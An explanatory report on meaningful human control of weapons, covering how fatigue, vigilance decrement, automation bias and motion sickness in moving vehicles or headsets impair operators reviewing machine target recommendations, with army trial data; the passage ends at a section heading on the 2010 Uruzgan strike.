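# Operator Fatigue, Interface Burden and Meaningful Human Control of Weapons

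## What meaningful human control asks of an operator

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to judge its use and answer for it. The phrase comes from a debate over autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can select and attack a target without further human action. The requirement matters just as much for decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options, such as targets, and leave the formal decision to a person. Many governments and armed forces promise that a person will approve each use of force that a machine recommends. In practice, that promise depends on an operator, the person who watches, approves, directs or stops the system. Operators include analysts who check lists of proposed targets.

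Operators work shifts, and may do so in a moving vehicle with a headset on, or in a control room at four in the morning with several alerts open at once. They may have only seconds to respond to a recommendation. Determining whether a person in that position is still judging the recommendation or only approving it requires concepts from law and policy as well as psychology.

### Origin of the phrase

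In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was looser. A 2011 note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The note called it "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be lawful as long as the controlling system had properly weighed the legal principles.

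A month later, Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, compared the promise with the doctrine in *Killer Robots* (2013). The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in that paper. Article 36 included the word "meaningful" because somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing.

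Others soon took up the wording. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war"; Britain was the only one of 26 nations to call existing law sufficient, according to International Business Times' *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In November Human Rights Watch (2013) asked for "meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions" at a Geneva meeting of the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. Those states scheduled talks on autonomous weapons for the following May. The French ambassador in the chair told Arms Control Today that the talks were "a first step toward building a common understanding". For those talks, Article 36 (2014)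 urged governments to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement. Agreement on the wording has been hard to reach. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law, pointed out for the Modern War Institute at West Point that American policy uses "appropriate human judgment" instead.

Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", but others often dropped those last words when they used the phrase. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguished control over individual attacks from control over weapon systems and control over their critical functions. The choice among these determines how much work falls on the operator. If a commander controls a weapon system by switching it on in a suitable place, one good decision in the morning may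 be enough, but if people must control each attack, somebody has to make a new judgment every time, even at the end of a shift.

Article 36 (2016) based its defense of the stricter reading on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The law's rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and whether a target offers a military advantage depends on the circumstances at the time. The group argued that a machine therefore may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. It also feared that lawyers would stretch the word "attack" to cover whole operations as weapons became able to act alone for longer.

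### What the operator needs

Article 36's original paper listed information, action and accountability as requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need to know the target area, why a particular object came up as a target, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. A person should have to take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the result.

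Article 36's memorandum to the Geneva delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), offers the useful test case of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. A human acts before every shot but has no meaningful control. Article 36's 2016 paper takes this as one of its two starting premises, along with the premise that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. It also expands the list of what control requires. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the surroundings. They must be able to exercise judgment in time, and to intervene later if the weapon runs for long, because what the operator knew at the start becomes outdated. Accountability should extend beyond the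 commander to those who build the system and supply the information.

Trabucco finds the original three elements weak, arguing that the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather such information, that a compulsory human act sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes too late to alter how the weapon behaves. The first objection is correct, but a general duty on those who plan or decide does not settle how much of the information the person who presses "approve" must have in front of them, which is what matters for an operator. The objection about speed identifies a real drawback but leaves open whether it is justified.

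A more psychological list comes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, written for the same UN talks. On this account a commander or operator should:

- have full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
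- take an active part, mentally, in the attack;
- have enough time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack, and the harm it may do incidentally or by accident;
- have a means to suspend or abort the attack rapidly.

The list rests on a distinction between automatic thinking, which is quick and effortless, and deliberate thinking, which is slow, draws on attention and memory, and is easily disrupted by stress or hurry. Sharkey argues that automatic thinking takes over when deliberate thinking is disrupted, and that it is badly suited to targeting because it leads people to settle ambiguity at once, invent intentions, accept suggestions and ignore missing evidence. For example, an observer who sees people loading muck rakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles. A man firing a gun may seem hostile until the observer looks around and sees a wolf among his goats.

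Much of ordinary warfare would not meet a standard of "full" awareness, and Article 36 itself concedes that commanders already accept some uncertainty about effects. The list is better read as a description of what an operator needs in order to deliberate. It also explains why operator strain is relevant. Fatigue and haste leave the system's design unchanged but remove the active thought that the design was meant to support.

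In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked instead what must be true of a whole arrangement of people and machines for someone to be in control of it. They proposed two conditions. The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires an outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and grasps their own moral responsibility for it.

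Suppose a family moves into a building that a targeting system has marked as an arms store. If the system keeps recommending the building and a tired analyst keeps approving it, tracking has failed, because the family's presence ought to stop the strike but has no effect. Tracing may seem intact because the analyst's name is in the log, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the strike to be traceable to a person with real understanding. Neither condition requires that person to sit at the console, which is one reason for the dispute over whether control should be sought in the operator.

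### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Sharkey places these arrangements next to each other on a five-level scale. At the top level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a person chooses from the list. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it (in the loop). At the fourth, the program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it (on the loop). At the bottom level, the program selects targets and attacks without human involvement.

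Many countries had on-the-loop weapons in service by 2014, because operators on a ship or base under attack from several missiles at once may have no time to approve each interception separately. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) included in this category the systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle and the automatic modes of air and missile defences.

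If a tired or overloaded operator freezes, the attack is prevented when the operator is in the loop but goes ahead when the operator is on the loop. The label given to a system can hide which of these will happen. Trabucco imagines a drone that, fifteen seconds before a vehicle enters a residential area, requests authorisation to strike it. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires, killing six noncombatants. The operator was asked for approval, as if in the loop, but the lack of a reply counted as consent.

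The in-the-loop arrangement, however, protects people only against an operator's slowness. If strain makes the operator approve faster and look less, requiring a click adds little protection. Sharkey calls both arrangements unacceptable for this reason. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for directing missiles in flight, in which people who only had to approve the computer's choice became markedly less accurate when it was wrong. This is evidence that such conditions impair judgment, but it does not show that operators working under them never exercise any, and how much they retain can be measured.

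### Workload, fatigue and the long watch

Workload, interface burden and fatigue are different kinds of strain, though everyday speech often confuses them. Workload is the share of a person's limited attention and time that a task takes up. Interface burden is the physical and mental strain that screens, headsets, controls and alerts add to the task itself. Fatigue is reduced ability to perform, caused by lost sleep, the hour of the day or long work. An operator can be overloaded while well rested, or exhausted after hours with nothing to do but watch an empty sea.

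Research on the problem began with radar observers hunting submarines during the Second World War. On British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay, they missed more and more submarine echoes as their flights went on, despite, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, extensive training and obvious reasons to try. Psychologists now call this fall in the detection of rare signals during a watch the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why it happened.

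*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the dull clock that Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in twenty minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

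According to the National Academies, detection fell by about 10 percent over the first half-hour and then more gradually for the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. Mackworth also tried to motivate people. Some kept watch while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting did not help, but their detection rose sharply when the message came an hour in and encouraged them to try harder. Others learned beforehand that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone and that they should expect more signals while it was there, but this warning had no effect. Shalev concludes that a clearer sense of the task's purpose does not cure the decrement, which weakens the hope that the gravity of a strike will keep its reviewers alert.

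The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined the results of 37 studies and found that for stationary signals the loss was small and practically complete within about 35 minutes. Signals that made the eyes move produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that hardly any of the studies met his standards, because participants had too little practice and researchers rarely established before the watch began how well participants could see the signal.

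Watching a clock face also differs from reviewing recommendations in a targeting cell, where the operator gets a prompt each time and has richer material to look at. But both tasks involve a stream of similar events in which the one that matters is rare. The National Academies chapter reports that people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when the events around the signals come faster. A rapid flow of sound recommendations may therefore make a bad one harder to catch. The chapter also reports mixed effects of complexity. Some experiments with many displays found almost no decline in detection over several hours, while others found a steeper one. Mackworth's curve is thus a reason to suspect that long review shifts impair detection, but it can't be used to predict how many bad targets a given analyst will miss in the third hour.

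Operators who review machine recommendations also face automation bias, a hazard that Mackworth's watchkeepers did not. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, such as approving a target that the software has labelled a troop carrier but is actually an ambulance. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it, such as a school beside the target. A veto catches errors of commission at best, because when the software flags nothing, there is nothing on the screen to veto. Legal scholarship treats automation bias as one of several failures of awareness, and *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists it beside ignorance of how the system works and ignorance of the situation on the ground.

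### A test for the rubber stamp

Critics of military software often say that its operators merely rubber-stamp its recommendations. This charge can be tested if rubber-stamping is defined as being about as likely to approve a recommendation when it is wrong as when it is right. The test requires measuring how often an operator refuses wrong recommendations and how often the same operator refuses right ones.

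Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two into a single measure. Suppose that each recommendation strikes the operator as more or less suspicious. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, each spread along a bell curve. The operator refuses whatever passes a certain threshold of suspicion. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the operator's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

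d′ = z(refusals of wrong) − z(refusals of right)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of one half becomes 0, about 84 percent becomes +1, and about 16 percent becomes −1. An example with three invented reviewers shows how this works.

| Reviewer | Refuses wrong | Refuses right | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 0.84 − (−1.28) | about 2.1 |
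| Tired | 25% | 5% | −0.67 − (−1.64) | about 1.0 |
| Rubber stamp | 2% | 2% | −2.05 − (−2.05) | 0 |

The tired reviewer lets three out of four wrong recommendations through but is not a rubber stamp, because they are still five times as likely to refuse a recommendation when the machine is wrong as when it is right. Somebody who refuses half of all recommendations at random scores zero, just as a reviewer who approves everything does, because their approval carries no more information than an automatic yes. A good score therefore also requires accepting sound recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the most demanding form of oversight as intervening when outputs are wrong while trusting a system that is working well.

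A low refusal rate does not by itself prove that review is poor, because the recommendations may be good. Suppose one recommendation in a hundred is wrong. A sharp reviewer who refuses 80 percent of the wrong ones and 1 percent of the right ones will refuse slightly fewer than two in every hundred. The rubber stamp in the table refuses two. Their logs would show similar refusal rates, although the sharp reviewer stops 80 percent of the bad strikes and the rubber stamp stops only 2 percent.

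The reason refusals fall also matters. If the rested reviewer kept a d′ of 2.1 but grew so reluctant to object that they refused only 25 percent of wrong recommendations, their refusals of right ones would drop to about one in 390. Their ability to detect errors would be unchanged, but their threshold for refusing would be higher, perhaps because a superior dislikes delays. The tired reviewer in the table has a higher threshold and is also worse at detecting errors. Different instructions might reduce reluctance, but would do little for someone who can no longer tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

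Researchers have argued over two explanations for the vigilance decrement since 1963. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to two studies from that year. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people on watch became more cautious about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that they became worse at seeing it. Klein and Feltmate stress another possibility, that people sometimes stop attending to the display. Such lapses are hard to tell from a loss of sensitivity. If the rested reviewer examined just under a third of the recommendations properly and approved the rest without examining them, the refusal rates would be 25 percent and about 3 percent, and d′ would be 1.2, close to the tired reviewer's score. Recent experiments lean towards caution and lapses as the main causes, according to Hemmerich and colleagues. The distinction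 matters less for control than for psychology, because a target that was examined badly or not at all has been approved without proper judgment.

Teichner refused to use d′ for watchkeeping because false alarms were so rare that a few more or fewer could badly distort the result. Refusals of right recommendations may be just as rare. If the true rate of such refusals is 0.1 percent and a small sample suggests 1 percent, d′ comes out about 0.8 too low. There is also no set score above zero at which approval becomes meaningful, because that depends on how many wrong strikes a reviewer may miss, which is a judgment about acceptable harm and can't be calculated.

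The largest difficulty in calculating d′ is knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know because they planted the errors, and an army could do the same in exercises. In war, a refused target usually leaves no evidence of whether the refusal was right. Assessors can therefore seldom calculate d′ for real cases and have to check instead whether the conditions for judgment were present, using four questions that cover most of those conditions.

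One question is what the operator could see, including the picture of the target, the reason for the recommendation, and any evidence against it.

The relevant measure of time is how much the operator has left for one decision after attending to other tasks.

Meaningful human control depends partly on whether the operator could refuse. A "reject" button is poor evidence of this if the system acts when the operator doesn't respond or if superiors punish delay. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

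When an exhausted crew carries out a mistaken attack, strain is a plausible cause, but rested crews make mistakes too, so evidence is needed that strain changed the decision. The best evidence compares the same people doing the same task when rested and when tired. An investigator's finding that a particular operator missed a particular message because of overload is weaker but still substantial evidence. A long shift on the duty roster, with nothing to connect it to the error, supports only a suspicion.

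## Motion sickness in army trials: the command vehicle and the headset

In the late 1990s NASA and the US Army gave the same soldiers the same tests in a classroom, in a parked vehicle and in a moving one. Such comparisons give the best evidence of whether strain matters. Later trials involved soldiers who controlled robots from vehicles and soldiers who fought with a display in front of their eyes. None of these trials measured whether soldiers approved or refused targets that a machine had recommended, so nobody can use them to calculate d′ or estimate how many wrong targets a sick operator would approve. They did measure abilities used in reviewing such targets, including reaction time, reasoning, and finding and hitting a target.

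### Sensory conflict

The standard explanation of motion sickness is sensory conflict, a theory that the psychologists James Reason and J. J. Brand set out in 1975. *Motion Sickness Literature Review* (Burcham, 2019) summarises it for the Army. The brain tracks the body's position using signals from the eyes, the balance organs of the inner ear, and the muscles. According to the theory, the brain expects these signals in familiar combinations, and people become ill when the combinations are unfamiliar. With time the brain learns the new combinations and the illness fades, although about 5 percent of people never adapt.

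An operator reading a screen in a windowless vehicle sees text and walls that hardly move, while the inner ear senses the hills and turns. A head-worn display can also cause a conflict between the eyes and the inner ear, even when the wearer is on firm ground. Normally the scene shifts left when a person turns right, but on some headsets the displayed objects stay straight ahead, as Redden, Pettitt and colleagues (2010) note in *Scaling Robotic Displays*. Burcham describes an experiment in which nine people flew a simulated aircraft using a headset, once on land and once aboard a ship. Their sickness scores rose in both places, and the ship's gentle motion made no significant difference.

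Another experiment in Burcham's review supports the theory more directly. Twelve people drove a car while watching the road through a camera that followed their head movements. Their sickness scores averaged 17.7 when the camera could turn and nod but not tilt sideways. The average fell to 8.4 when the camera could also tilt, which made the picture match their head movements more closely.

*Soldier Performance Issues in C2 "On the Move"* (Hill and Tauson, 2005) attributes motion sickness to slow movement, below half a cycle per second, which is about the rhythm of a boat in a swell. Faster vibration at four to eight cycles per second greatly disrupts what people can do, and at around 30 it makes the eyes resonate in their sockets, which impairs vision. Hill and Tauson stress that shaking impairs sight and hand control to some degree even in people who do not feel ill.

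Motion can make people drowsy without making them vomit or even feel nauseous. In 1976 Graybiel and Knepton named this milder reaction the sopite syndrome. Its signs include yawning, sleepiness, headaches and indifference to one's own fate, and Burcham notes that they regularly go unnoticed. Rocking a baby's cradle has a similar effect. Researchers have disagreed about whether the drowsiness is a symptom of motion sickness or a separate response to the same movement, because it appears in people who otherwise feel well and can persist after they have adapted and the nausea has gone.

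Sleepiness and indifference, though milder than vomiting, may be more dangerous in an operator who controls weapons, because the operator may keep working without noticing any change. Vomiting is obvious to the operator and everyone else in the vehicle. As operators get used to the vehicle, their nausea may also go away while the sleepiness remains.

### The Command and Control Vehicle

During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army's command posts could not keep up with its advancing troops. According to Hill and Tauson, the Army's response was the Command and Control Vehicle, an armoured tracked vehicle with four computer workstations in the back. Staff were expected to work in the crew compartment, which had no view of the outside, while the vehicle was moving.

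Some operators became ill in early tests. In one Army study, only one of 17 participants vomited, but 12 had reportedly taken Dramamine, a motion sickness drug that can itself cause drowsiness and blurred vision. The study therefore could not separate the effects of the vehicle from those of the drug.

NASA researchers who worked on sickness in astronauts ran the next study, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and told participants to avoid such drugs. Cowings, Toscano and DeRoshia (1998), in *An Evaluation of the Frequency and Severity of Motion Sickness Incidences*, tested eight soldiers, who played a video game on a screen while the vehicle moved and took performance tests when it stopped. Seven reported at least one symptom, and one man vomited twice. The most common symptom was drowsiness, with 19 reports. It was most noticeable on the supposedly level course, a series of low hills that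 the researchers compared to waves at sea.

The eighth man reported no symptoms, but his performance deteriorated more than that of the man who had vomited. He may not have noticed the effect, or may have thought that only severe symptoms were worth reporting. The study could not establish what caused the group's decline. The four men who knew the vehicle well all sat in the forward-facing front seat, which was reputed to be the best, and the participants had slept only four to seven hours the night before.

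*Effects of Command and Control Vehicle (C2V) Operational Environment on Soldier Health* (Cowings, Toscano and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial designed to separate the effects of seating and movement. After two days of classroom training, each of 24 soldiers (16 men and 8 women) had 12 days of field tests, one day in each of the four seats in three vehicles with different layouts. In one vehicle, all four seats faced forward. In the other two, only the front seat faced forward, and the other three were set at 20 or 90 degrees to the direction of travel.

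A field test lasted about four hours. It began with 15 to 20 minutes parked, followed by four drives of about 40 minutes over minor roads and tank trails, with a halt of 15 to 20 minutes after each. In each of these conditions the soldiers rated their symptoms and mood and took seven short computer tests:

- pressing a key as soon as one of three boxes on the screen filled in;
- matching symbols to numbers with the help of a code;
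- deciding whether two patterns of asterisks were the same;
- judging whether a sentence such as "A precedes B" correctly described a pair of letters;
- working out which hand of a turned or upside-down figure held a given pattern;
- tapping keys quickly with the preferred hand;
- tapping them with the other hand.

All 24 soldiers reported symptoms, and 55 percent reported moderate to severe ones. Depending on the vehicle, 60 to 70 percent reported drowsiness, 40 to 56 percent headache and 35 to 42 percent nausea. Only 15 percent vomited, and it tended to be the same people each time. Observers recorded 16 soldiers falling asleep between tasks, 37 times in all. In most seats the share reporting drowsiness doubled or tripled once the vehicle started moving. Heart rates fell at the same time, as they would in people becoming less alert, and the soldiers rated their own motivation and concentration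 lower.

The researchers counted a soldier as impaired if scores on at least five of the seven tests fell at least 5 percent below the classroom baseline. They estimated that this would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Eleven of the 24 soldiers met this definition of impairment, and 22 scored that far below baseline on at least two tests.

Cowings and colleagues converted the losses into equivalent blood alcohol levels, a more familiar measure. They used an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which volunteers drank alcohol and took an older version of the same tests. They fitted lines relating blood alcohol to the percentage lost on the tests, then used these to estimate the alcohol level that matched each soldier's loss. A soldier whose average score fell by 10.5 percent had an equivalent level of 0.083 percent. While the vehicle was moving, eight soldiers had equivalent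 levels above 0.08 percent, the legal limit in most American states, and 19 were above 0.025 percent, the lowest level linked to significant errors in a study of pilots in a flight simulator.

One soldier withdrew. The individual results that Cowings and colleagues list for the other 23 give the following averages.

| Condition | Average change from classroom baseline | Soldiers above the 0.08 equivalent |
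|---|---|---|
| Parked | −1% | 3 |
| Moving | −8% | 8 |
| Halted between drives | −5% | 5 |

The effect of motion varied widely between soldiers. Three did better in the moving vehicle than in the classroom, while the worst affected lost almost a third of their score. A commander who knew only that performance drops by an average of 8 percent on the move could not tell whether the person at the targeting screen was unaffected or as slow and inaccurate as somebody well over the drink-drive limit.

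Seat layout made no significant difference to symptoms. The combined test score fell significantly in two of the vehicles but not in the one whose seats all faced forward, though the researchers warned against taking this as proof that its layout was better. The comparison was also uneven, because the vehicle with seats at 90 degrees arrived more than two weeks late and the soldiers who rode in it already had more practice.

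Cowings and colleagues also concluded that short halts did not substantially reduce symptoms or the loss of performance. This is clearly true of the symptoms, which in one vehicle were worse during halts than on the move. During halts, however, the soldiers regained on average about half of the test performance they had lost when driving rather than parked. An operator who stops the vehicle before reviewing a target would probably judge it somewhat better, but the soldiers did not fully recover in 15 or 20 minutes.

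### What the test scores can support

The trial is good evidence that movement caused some of the loss. The parked period always came first, so boredom and tiredness could have built up during the hours that followed. But the soldiers did better during the later halts than while driving, which the passage of time alone can't explain.

It is less clear how much of the loss was due to sickness. Most of the vehicle's vibration was at around five cycles per second, a rate that interferes with hand movements, and Cowings and colleagues suspected that it had slowed the soldiers on the two tapping tests. Some soldiers may also have taken tests soon after waking from a nap, when people are often slow. Three soldiers were above the 0.08 equivalent before the vehicle had moved, and two of these reported severe nausea or vomiting while it was still parked. The researchers suggested that earlier rides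 had conditioned them to feel ill when they got in.

The baseline is also uncertain. The soldiers repeated the tests between 31 and 86 times and improved with practice, so the researchers used the average of the last classroom session before the rides and a session after them as the baseline. They acknowledged that their percentages still needed checking with each person's practice effect removed. The alcohol figures are uncertain for the same reason. They also describe only test scores, and do not mean that the soldiers were as reckless or had as little self-control as someone who had been drinking.

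The test that most resembles an operator's work, comparing patterns of asterisks, was the only one of the seven on which movement had no significant effect. Cowings and colleagues likened it to noticing changes on a radar screen or map. Comparing simple patterns for a minute or so is much easier than deciding whether a blurred vehicle is an ambulance, so the result does not show that target review would be unaffected by movement. It does mean that one cannot assume every part of the task suffers equally. The reasoning test, on which performance got significantly worse, is a closer match for checking whether the evidence supports a recommendation.

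Hill and Tauson also cite a study in a modified M113, an older armoured carrier, in which participants were 7 to 46 percent less accurate and 7 to 40 percent slower at thinking tasks when the vehicle was moving. In another study, 74 percent of the Marines who worked at computers in a moving amphibious vehicle reported moderate to severe sickness. In a Canadian survey summarised by Burcham, trainee platoon commanders in an armoured vehicle most often complained of drowsiness, warmth and headaches, which were also the three most common complaints in the American trial.

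Asking operators whether they feel fit would miss some of those affected. One soldier in the 1999 trial reported few symptoms but performed badly throughout, with an equivalent alcohol level of 0.143 percent on the move. Like the symptom-free man at Yuma, this soldier might have told a commander in good faith that nothing was wrong. Lack of sleep may worsen the effect. Another soldier, who had slept for an hour and a half, had scores fall by 33.5 percent on one day's tests, the largest drop in the trial, but it is impossible to tell from one case how much was due to the short night and how much to the ride.

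The available remedies all have drawbacks. Anti-sickness drugs can make people sleepy, as motion sickness itself does. Choosing only people who tolerate the motion would leave commanders with fewer operators to assign. Cowings had developed a method for training people to control their own bodily responses. It had worked for astronauts and pilots, but Hill and Tauson were unsure whether it would help soldiers in ground vehicles.

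### Robots controlled from a moving vehicle

A soldier who remotely steers a robotic vehicle while riding in another sees the robot's turns on the screen but feels those of the vehicle they are in. What the eyes see may therefore not match what the inner ear senses, even when both vehicles are moving.

*Indirect Vision Driving With Fixed Flat Panel Displays* (Smyth, Gombash and Burcham, 2001) reports an early trial in which eight people drove a military truck round a flat, well-marked course, either looking out normally or watching screens fed by roof cameras. They drove 26.5 percent faster with normal vision and found the screens more work. Most reported some discomfort associated with motion sickness when they used the screens.

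In the summer of 2020 a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested the arrangement the Army had in mind for combat. Soldiers in modified Bradley armoured vehicles controlled four armed robots, which were old M113 carriers fitted with new electronics. Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020) reported that each robot needed a driver and a gunner, although the Army hoped that by 2035 one person would control 12 robots. The drivers could not feel the ground, and they could not hear the engine because nobody had thought to put a microphone on the robot. Software helped to spot targets, but people decided whether to fire. The software worked well only when the robot was standing still, because its sights bounced too much on the move.

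The operators also had to send reports and coordinate the evacuation of casualties. Major Corey Wallace, who worked on the programme, told reporters that they "have a lot on their plates", and the Army considered adding an experienced sergeant to oversee each pair of robots. Operators would have to find time for any review of target recommendations among their other duties. *Soldiers Stress Test the Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Aliotta, 2022) reports that the Army also concluded from the experiment that a two-person crew could move, shoot and communicate, but that technology would have to lighten the mental load in long operations.

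The gunnery results were better than this might suggest. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for four crews over seven engagements. Three crews met the qualifying standard in at least six. The least experienced crew met it in only three, because it was slow both to identify targets and to engage them.

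The soldiers had little trust in the machines. The robots' drivers rated their vehicles' trustworthiness at an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and crews did many tasks by hand that the software could have done. This is the opposite of rubber-stamping, but it is weak evidence of how soldiers would treat a mature system. The prototypes often went wrong, so distrust was reasonable, and people may check less as a machine becomes more reliable. Brewer and colleagues did not measure motion sickness, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the crews' difficulties.

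Redden and colleagues had already compared a handheld screen with a helmet-mounted one for soldiers on foot. Officer candidates at Fort Benning, Georgia, steered a small robot round a course and looked for objects along the way. They took longer, made more driving errors and reported a higher workload with the helmet display. Soldiers who stood still while driving the robot also found more of the objects than those who walked. The researchers concluded that, until robots could navigate more independently, most soldiers would be unable to multitask well enough to control one while walking.

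### The IVAS headset

Ten years after that experiment, the Army was developing a much more ambitious helmet display. The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), built by Microsoft, combined a see-through screen with night-vision and thermal sensors, a compass and maps. It could also show the view from the soldier's rifle sight. The Army intended to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it, and Stars and Stripes (2022) put the potential cost at $21.9 billion over a decade.

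In May and June 2022 an infantry company tested the first production version, IVAS 1.0, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, while the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, observed. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, soldiers carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with their existing equipment. They also fired live ammunition with both sets of equipment, by day and by night, on three ranges: one for individuals firing from a fixed position, one for pairs on the move, and one for squads on the move.

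The company carried out its missions more successfully with the old equipment. On the firing range for pairs, soldiers wearing the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. A majority reported at least one physical symptom from a list that included disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headaches, nausea, neck strain and tunnel vision.

These findings are stronger evidence of an interface burden than of an effect of sickness. The soldiers used both sets of equipment on the same ranges, so the poorer shooting can reasonably be attributed to the headset. But DOT&E reported the symptoms and the shooting separately, and did not show that the soldiers who felt ill were the ones who missed. Dim pictures and a narrow field of view could have slowed a soldier who felt well. Some symptoms, such as neck strain, also have more to do with a heavy helmet than with sensory conflict.

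Soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe through the headset. This is a more basic problem for meaningful human control than nausea, because soldiers who can't identify the people in front of them have no grounds for approving or refusing an attack, however alert they are. DOT&E listed the complaint among the reasons for soldiers' dissatisfaction, along with poor low-light vision and limited peripheral vision. It did not count mistaken identifications, so the complaint doesn't show how often they happened.

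The Army responded by redesigning the headset in stages. It planned to issue 5,000 of the first headsets, made more reliable, and 5,000 of version 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor, while Microsoft developed version 1.2 with a new shape. In August 2024, two infantry squads tried version 1.2 at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. They checked whether it worked with their weapons, how well its sensors performed, and whether its network could support robots. DOT&E watched parts of this assessment but did not count it as an operational test, and recommended one under realistic and stressful conditions.

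The Army had scheduled that test for April 2025 but cancelled it in the same month that it approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. According to DOT&E, the Army also decided not to test, produce or field any further version of IVAS. No operational test therefore established whether the new shape had relieved the symptoms that soldiers reported in 2022.

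In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions did not meet soldiers' needs and would go into storage, though the Army might use some for testing. Seck (2026) reported in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* that an Army evaluation had found them hard to wear and no better than existing equipment. The Army told Task & Purpose that it made the decision after buying the headsets, because of soldiers' feedback and unacceptable reliability. It had also received more than 400 prototypes of version 1.2. It considered their reliability and low-light vision sufficiently improved, but found them too expensive to produce in quantity.

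### Soldier Borne Mission Command

In September 2025 the Army chose Anduril to develop prototypes for the successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. By the following summer the company had not delivered one, according to Defence Industry Europe, and the Army was using IVAS 1.2 headsets as stand-ins for tests. Anduril was meanwhile showing its own headset, EagleEye, which moves the battery from the head to the soldier's chest armour. That should reduce neck strain, but a lighter helmet does not by itself resolve a conflict between what the eyes see and what the inner ear senses. GAO expected the effort, which began in 2018, to take more than 12 years to produce a first usable capability.

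Some developers want such displays to do more than show maps and sights. In October 2026 the chief executive of Rivet, a startup that makes smart glasses for soldiers, described a future in which a soldier commands an AI agent that in turn commands robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Such an agent would take over the steering that soldiers at Fort Benning could not manage while walking, and so might give robots the independence that Redden and colleagues had said they would need.

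It would also change the soldier's task. A soldier steering a single robot has roughly the robot's view and notices when it goes the wrong way, but one commanding an agent has to judge its choices from whatever the glasses display, possibly for several drones at once and while walking over rough ground. An exercise with planted errors could show whether soldiers can do this by testing them first standing still and rested, then on the move at the end of a 72-hour mission.

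## Long shifts: drone crews and the 2010 Uruzgan strike

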